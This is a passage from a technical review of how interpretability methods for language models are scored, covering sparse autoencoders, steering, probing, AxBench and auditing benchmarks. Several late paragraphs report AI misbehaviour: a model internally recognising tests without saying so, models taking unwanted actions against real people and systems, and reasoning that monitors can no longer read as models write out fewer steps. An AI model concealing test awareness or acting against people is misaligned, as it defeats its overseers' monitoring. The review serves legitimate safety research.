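| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the pretrained model brought more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but the text was much worse. About a third of the less frequent concepts also never became active, however strongly Madsen and colleagues added the concepts' directions. They attribute both problems to training: the model had not been trained with added concept directions, so it had not learned to respond to them.

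The model's design may explain why concept contribution gave no warning. Steerling-8B uses one set of weights to compute a known concept's activation from the vector, then multiplies that activation by a separate direction, K, to produce the output. Concept contribution measures the second step. Adding K to the vector raises the activation only if the first set of weights responds to K, which pretraining did not require. Otherwise, the added vector can still reach the logits through the unknown concepts or the residual, so the text might change without any of the change being attributed to the concept.

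In the four steering phases of mid-training, Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction at some tokens and trained the model to activate the concept and favour its typical words there. To measure the effect, they ran 10 billion tokens of mid-training with and without these phases. The combined score was 1.189 with them and 1.088 without, and most of the difference was in quality. The pretrained model scored 1.020, so about 40% of the total gain came from the rest of mid-training. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

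After the full mid-training run, steering scored 1.148, about the same as prompting. However, the prompting score comes from the pretrained model, and prompting may also have improved. Concept contribution hardly rose during the run, so it would not have shown how much the model's response to steering had improved.

The combined score is also inflated, because it averages each measure over all the texts before combining them. Suppose half the texts are full of the concept but unreadable (concept 2, fluency 0), and the other half are fluent but unrelated to it (concept 0, fluency 2). Both averages are 1, so the combined score is 1, even though every text scores 0 on one of the measures. When Madsen and colleagues computed the harmonic mean for each text and then averaged the results, steering scored 0.843 before mid-training and 0.963 after it.

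### Latents with a large share of the activation

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that SAE scores lack a common purpose. In their view, the latents should together form a set of units to which one can attribute an output in a way that people understand. From this they derive five criteria:

- Non-redundancy: no two latents stand for the same concept.
- Completeness: every concept has a latent.
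- Monosemanticity: no latent mixes unrelated concepts.
- No dead units: every latent is active on some inputs.
- Sparsity: few latents are active on any one input, so that a person can take in the explanation.

Zhang and Wang say that a dictionary has to meet these criteria to be useful for explanation, but that meeting them doesn't show how later layers use the latents.

They also object to averaging scores over all latents equally, because a few latents account for much of the activity. They define a latent's *dominance* on an input x as its share of the total activation:

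ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / (|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + … + |fₘ(x)|)

In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents together had 7.8% of the activation, out of dictionaries with thousands of latents.

Their *dominance-aware monosemanticity evaluation* (DAME) sorts latents into four equal groups by average dominance and scores each group separately. For each question, a judge reads a latent's description and three examples, one each with low, medium and high activation, and ranks the examples by activation. The score is the share of questions where the judge gets the full order right. Random guessing would score one in six on average.

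Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. This small difference appeared in 65% of the SAEs, and it persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents that were active equally often or used other models as describer and judge. It was largest for BatchTopK SAEs, at 5.9 points, and two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant difference.

A latent can get a low DAME score without being polysemantic. For example, if it responds only to month names, but more strongly to some than others for no reason a description could capture, the judge will often get the order wrong. Zhang and Wang therefore also tested 210 SAEs without a judge, on artificial data with known concepts. There too, the dominant latents were less likely to be active within a single concept.

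Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as near-duplicates if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

Dominance measures a latent's share of activation, not its effect on the output, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation. Suppose two latents have activations of 8 and 2, so their dominance is 80% and 20%. Each unit of activation of the first adds the same amount to the logits of "October" and "September", while each unit of the second adds 1.5 more to "October" than to "September". Then only the second latent affects the choice between the months, raising the logit of "October" by 3 relative to "September". Dominance also depends on an arbitrary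 scale unless all directions have the same length, because doubling a latent's activation and halving the length of its direction changes its dominance but not the reconstruction. Testing whether the latents that matter most to the output are less interpretable would require ranking them by how much removing each one changes the output.

One of their examples does include an intervention. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active on 366 tokens in total and shared only seven, so a describer would reasonably give them different descriptions. But their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and when Zhang and Wang added each direction to prompts where neither latent was active, both raised the logit of "aim" by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61). The latents activate on mostly different tokens but have almost the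 same effect on the output, a pattern Zhang and Wang call *feature sharding*.

### Replacing latents with their descriptions

If descriptions capture what latents do, a model should still work when predictions made from the descriptions replace the latents' real activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested this on one feedforward block of Pythia-160M. They first replaced the block with a *transcoder*, which is built like an SAE but learns to predict the block's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, of which 32 could be active on a token.

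For each of 10,000 texts, Llama 3 8B read every latent's description and rated from 0 to 10 how active the latent should be on the last token. Paulo and Belrose converted the ratings to activations, kept the 32 highest, and computed the block's output from those. They then measured how well the model predicted the next token.

With the transcoder's real activations, the model performed like a version of Pythia that had seen only 25% of its training data. With activations predicted from the descriptions, it performed like one that had seen 10–15%, about the same as when the transcoder's output was set to zero. Using predicted activations only for the latents with the best detection scores was hardly better than switching those latents off, and using them for randomly chosen latents was worse than switching those off. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

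False alarms cause most of the problem. Since 32,736 latents are inactive on any given token, a judge that classifies 99% of them correctly still marks more than 300 as active, ten times the number that really are. The actual judge classified roughly 80% correctly, which means around 6,500 false alarms per token. A detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples hides this problem, as the example with month names showed.

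To reduce the false alarms, Paulo and Belrose replaced each prediction with the real activation of the same rank. If a latent is active on one token in 1,000, only the highest thousandth of its predictions stay above zero. This helped a lot, but it also removed many correct predictions. The calibration used a limited sample. When they matched the predictions to the real distribution of activations, the model did better than with zeros in their place, and they expect that a larger sample would also help.

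The experiment tests descriptions severely, because thousands of small errors add up on every token. It is less informative about the latents themselves, which preserved more of the model's performance with their real activations. The judge was also a small model that rated each latent in isolation, so a stronger judge might do better with the same descriptions. In their later work on the intruder test, Paulo and Belrose call these results mostly negative and note that ordinary description scores are entirely correlational.

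### Why the measures disagree

Some disagreements come from correlated concepts. Texts that mention a month often mention a year, so a probe for months may partly rely on a direction for years. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the information about both. If the directions for months and years have a cosine similarity of 0.6, deleting the month direction shortens the year direction to 80% of its length. A drop in performance could come from the lost information about years, even if the model never uses the month.

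Backup pathways have the opposite effect and make a concept that the model uses look unimportant. Suppose two month latents are active, and a later layer adds 3 to the logits of day numbers if at least one of them is active. Removing either latent alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the logits by 3. An attribution method that divides the credit equally would give each latent 1.5. These results are all correct because they measure different things.

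BERT has something like these backups. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had recovered the information, either from other words or from traces that a linear probe couldn't detect. Something similar may explain why Huang and colleagues saw little effect when they tried to edit neurons according to the neurons' descriptions.

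Interventions can also push a model outside its normal range. To compute output scores, Arad and colleagues raised a latent's activation by ten times that of the most active latent on the token, which no ordinary text would do. The model's response may be poor evidence of what the latent does at its usual strength. A weaker intervention may be too weak for some latents, because they differ in how much amplification they need, so testing every latent at one strength can make an effective one look ineffective. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the amplification needed partly depends on how many other latents in the dictionary have similar directions, with correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, the number of similar latents predicted whether a latent could be steered at all, but not how strong the intervention had to be.

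Finally, contributions can cancel. If Steerling-8B's known concepts together add 3 to the logit of "October" and its unknown concepts together subtract 3, concept contribution is large for both parts. Removing either part changes the logit by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Someone who only tested them together would conclude that they don't matter.

### What a high score allows one to say

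The table assumes that the study used suitable controls, such as random directions for a deletion or new texts for a description.

| High score on | What one may say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder test | A judge can see what the tested examples have in common. | Which cases the unit misses, and whether it affects the output |
| Description score | The description predicts the unit's activity on texts like those tested. | Whether it does so when active texts are rare, and what the unit does |
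| Match with a labelled concept | The unit separates the labelled examples from the others in the test. | Whether it also responds to concepts that nobody labelled |
| Probe | This kind of probe can read the property from the representation. | Whether the model uses the property |
| Attribution to concepts | The concepts receive much of the credit under the chosen definition. | Whether their labels are right, and what would happen without them |
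| Removal | The output depends on something in the part removed. | Whether that is the named concept or something correlated with it |
| Steering | Adding the direction at this strength has the intended effect. | Whether the model normally uses the direction in this way |
| Replacement by predictions | The descriptions together preserve enough for the model to work. | Whether each single description is right |

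## Do higher scores make a representation more useful?

People want interpretable representations so that they can detect a property, change what a model writes, or discover something unexpected about the model. If the scores measure progress towards these aims, methods that score well should achieve them better than simpler tools that weren't designed to be interpretable. In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with such tools, and the simpler tools usually performed better.

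### Detecting a known property

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The probes used the vectors that Gemma 2 9B computes for the last token of each text. The SAE probes were sparse probes, limited to 16 or 128 latents. The researchers compared them with five ordinary classifiers trained directly on the vectors, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They expected the SAE probes to have less to learn because latents are already supposed to correspond to concepts, which should help most when the training data are poor.

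Someone who trains many probes and reports the best test result will find some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the probe with the highest AUROC on separate validation data for each task before testing it. They did this once with the ordinary classifiers alone and once with the SAE probes added. The difference in test scores measures how much SAE probes help someone who already has the ordinary classifiers. It can be negative, because an SAE probe may score highest on the validation data by chance and then do worse on the test than the classifier it replaced.

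With up to 1,024 training examples per task, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the training data worse by using as few as two examples, varying one class's share from 5% to 95%, or flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions.

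They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected that phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all. Nothing in the description suggests that the latent is limited to English.

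Description scores and reconstruction scores were poor guides to these probing results. Sparser SAEs made worse probes, although Karvonen and colleagues had found that they often get better description scores. Newer SAE designs reconstruct vectors better at the same sparsity, but across eight designs there was no statistically significant gain in probing. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers conclude that reconstruction may not be a good proxy for the tasks people care about. The sae-probes benchmark, which is built on their datasets, was the least noisy of the task scores in Chanin's audit. But it only ranks SAEs against one another, so even a reliable ranking doesn't show that the top SAE is worth using.

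Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in a 2025 post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Ordinary linear probes performed nearly perfectly, and probes on a few SAE latents did worse. The team had expected the SAE probes to be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Because of these results, they gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

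Neither study shows that latents fail to represent real concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even knowing the model's true concepts might improve a probe only a little. A linear probe can learn one direction from labelled examples without identifying the thousands of others.

### How the baseline decides the result

A 2024 Anthropic study found that SAE probes performed slightly better than ordinary ones. This result may be specific to the study's single dataset, which Kantamneni and colleagues could not test, but they found another possible reason. The Anthropic probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while theirs used only its activation on the last token. When they switched to the Anthropic method, the share of tasks on which SAE probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

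This comparison gave the SAE probes the whole text and the ordinary probes one token. The Anthropic study avoided this imbalance by also taking the highest value of each dimension across the text for its ordinary probe, but a single dimension of the residual stream may not mean anything, so its maximum is not very informative. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to give weight to. With this probe included in the comparison, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. They report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard on the alternative.

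### Changing what a model writes

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the same concepts. It used 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE latents for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote training and test texts for every concept. The test texts included difficult negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

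For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring the concept into the answer. A judge gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with 2 for concept and fluency but 1 for the instruction scores 1.5.

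| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average vectors | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
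| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs do poorly at detection mostly when the latent is chosen because its description names the concept. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the latent that best separated the labelled texts, they closed about nine tenths of the gap to the best method. But SAEs then did only as well as a classifier that counts words, so the test is easy for any method that has labelled examples.

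Better detection did not lead to better steering. The latents chosen with labels steered slightly worse than those chosen by description, and the linear probe was almost the best at detection but among the worst at steering. For the nine methods that Wu and colleagues tested on both tasks, the Spearman correlation between detection and steering scores is only 0.33. Arad and colleagues had already found the same difference between what activates a latent and what effect it has.

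### A reply on steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because its latents had poor labels. They labelled latents with the tags that users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". Their detector counts a latent as present in a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the tokens. They then scored every pair of latent and tag with a version of F1 that assumes only one post in 1,000 has the tag:

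calibrated F1 = 2r / (1 + r + 999f)

Here r is the share of tagged posts that the latent detects, and f is the share of untagged posts that it wrongly flags. A latent with r = 0.9 and f = 0.02 scores 0.08, while one with r = 0.4 and f = 0.0005 scores 0.42. If half of all posts had the tag, the factor 999 would be 1 and the first latent would score higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.57. The calibrated score therefore favours latents that very rarely flag untagged posts, even if they miss many tagged ones.

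Jørgensen and Hansen dropped latents with very low output scores, kept the 50 best pairs from each forum and steered Gemma 2 9B with them. On several forums the results came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting was better. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. So the latents that best matched a tag also tended to produce that topic, a link between interpretability and usefulness that AxBench had not found. Jørgensen and Hansen also cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that found some correlation between interpretability and usefulness, mainly in very sparse SAEs. Sparsity made little difference in Jørgensen and Hansen's own experiments.

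The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts. The Stack Exchange tags were probably easier, since prompting also did better on them than on the old labels. It is fairer to compare SAE steering with prompting on the same tags. Steering was nearly as good as prompting at bringing in the concept, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

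The two studies also chose latents differently. Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts and looked for a latent for each one. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the best matches between about 131,000 latents and all the common tags, so they could ignore any tag without a good latent. Their result shows that a large dictionary contains some directions that steer well and that strict matching with labels can find them, but not that a researcher who needs a particular concept will find it there. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers report that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer, which gives another way to choose latents.

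### Discovering something unknown

In these studies, every method that beat SAEs at detection started from a concept somebody had named. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this as a real difference, because an SAE needs no list of concepts. Researchers won't train a probe to find a fault in a dataset unless they already suspect it is there.

Kantamneni and colleagues found two such faults. The first was in a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single latent seemed to be active on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it did not match the label were in fact ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of 1,000 labels, while native speakers had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check. The second fault was in a set of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82,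 but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop.

Ordinary probes could reveal both faults. Logistic regression also flagged the mislabelled sentences, and the other probe was most active on punctuation when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. However, they ran these checks after learning from the latents what to look for. Someone could have thought of such general checks beforehand, but the study doesn't show how often anyone would.

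The single latent also agreed with the language models' verdict on the mislabelled sentences considerably more often than logistic regression did. This is probably because training fits a probe to wrong labels as well as right ones, while a latent's activations don't depend on the labels. The latent was therefore better for finding errors in the data, but its accuracy over all sentences was about the same as logistic regression's, so it must have been worse on the correctly labelled ones.

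A fair test of discovery has to hide the answer from the investigator. *Auditing* benchmarks do this by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and asking an investigator to find out how. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this task to AI agents. Agents that could read text descriptions of the model's vectors did better than agents with baseline tools, and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data, where the misbehaviour might have been visible. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used such descriptions to find cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output, and they checked these findings with other methods.

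Lek and colleagues found that most claims in these same descriptions had no support in the text. An investigator can tolerate many false leads if each is easy to check and some are right, so a method can be useful for auditing even if it is an unreliable source of facts. A method that finds planted misbehaviour may not find misbehaviour that arises by accident, which could leave fainter traces.

### New priorities at the companies

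Two of the largest interpretability teams now judge their work more by such tasks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and would measure progress on *proxy tasks*, which are problems researchers can test today that resemble the ones they ultimately want to solve.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have taken unwanted actions against real people and computer systems, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Another is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative.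 Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Tools that translate vectors into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

By this standard, a high description score counts in an SAE's favour only if the descriptions help someone catch or explain misbehaviour. The baseline is a person or program that reads what the model writes. That baseline gets weaker as models write down less of their reasoning, so an interpretability tool could become more valuable without getting any better. Accuracy still matters, because a company that is given the wrong cause may fix the wrong thing. Proxy tasks can also mislead, as proxy scores can, if methods come to exploit features of the task that real cases lack.

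### Proposals for choosing a metric

Other researchers want general rules for what a claim about a model must show. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, proposes a unified framework for evaluating such claims. It also discusses the instability of latents across training seeds and the causal notions of necessity and sufficiency. A strict protocol based on these ideas would require that

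- SAEs trained with other seeds contain the same latent,
- removing the latent takes away the behaviour it supposedly causes, and
- adding the latent where it was absent produces that behaviour.

Paulo and Belrose's comparison of seeds suggests that many latents would fail the first requirement. Some latents that the model does use would fail the second because of backup pathways.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) first state who has to understand the model, then write down what that user needs and derive the metrics from those needs. Zhang and Wang similarly derived their criteria for SAEs from a purpose. The user that Barbiero and colleagues describe in detail has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time, and needs three things.

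The model must use concepts as the user does. One test is to make a change that the user thinks increases a concept, such as enlarging an apple in a picture, and check that the model's value for "size" rises too. The user's concepts must also determine the output, so changing anything else, such as the background, must not affect it. Debot and Marra's sidechannel independence score tests for a similar property. Finally, the model must combine concepts in ways the user can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions. The metric for each requirement is how far the model violates it.

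The derivation depends on an accurate description of the user. Barbiero and colleagues accept that different premises lead to different, internally consistent theories, so two teams can derive conflicting metrics without either making a mistake. The second requirement is also far too strict for many purposes. A company that wants to detect cyberattacks doesn't need a short list of concepts that determines everything the model writes, and no such list exists for an ordinary language model.

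### One claim under each standard

One could claim that the latent from the French test is the model's concept of a living room. Its measured AUROC is 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. Suppose also that it reappears in nine of ten other SAEs, that removing it harms the model's English sentences about living rooms but not its French ones, and that adding it makes the model mention living rooms in English text.

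| Standard | Result for the claim |
|---|---|
| Match with labelled English texts | Passes, with an AUROC of 0.99. |
| Improvement over ordinary probes | Fails as a tool, because English leaves almost nothing to gain and French performance is poor. What the latent represents remains open. |
| Stability, necessity and sufficiency | Passes for English and fails for living rooms in general. |
| Barbiero and colleagues, user who reads only English | Passes on the meaning of the concept. The model as a whole fails, because much else affects its output. |
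| Barbiero and colleagues, user who also reads French | Fails on meaning too, because adding the French phrase to a text should raise the activation and doesn't. |
| Auditing | Earns no credit, because it tells an investigator nothing about misbehaviour. |

The latent for ungrammatical sentences could fail the tests of stability and necessity and still be useful. Even if it appeared in only one SAE out of ten and removing it changed nothing, it would have helped researchers find wrong labels in a widely used dataset. Anyone can confirm those errors by reading the sentences.
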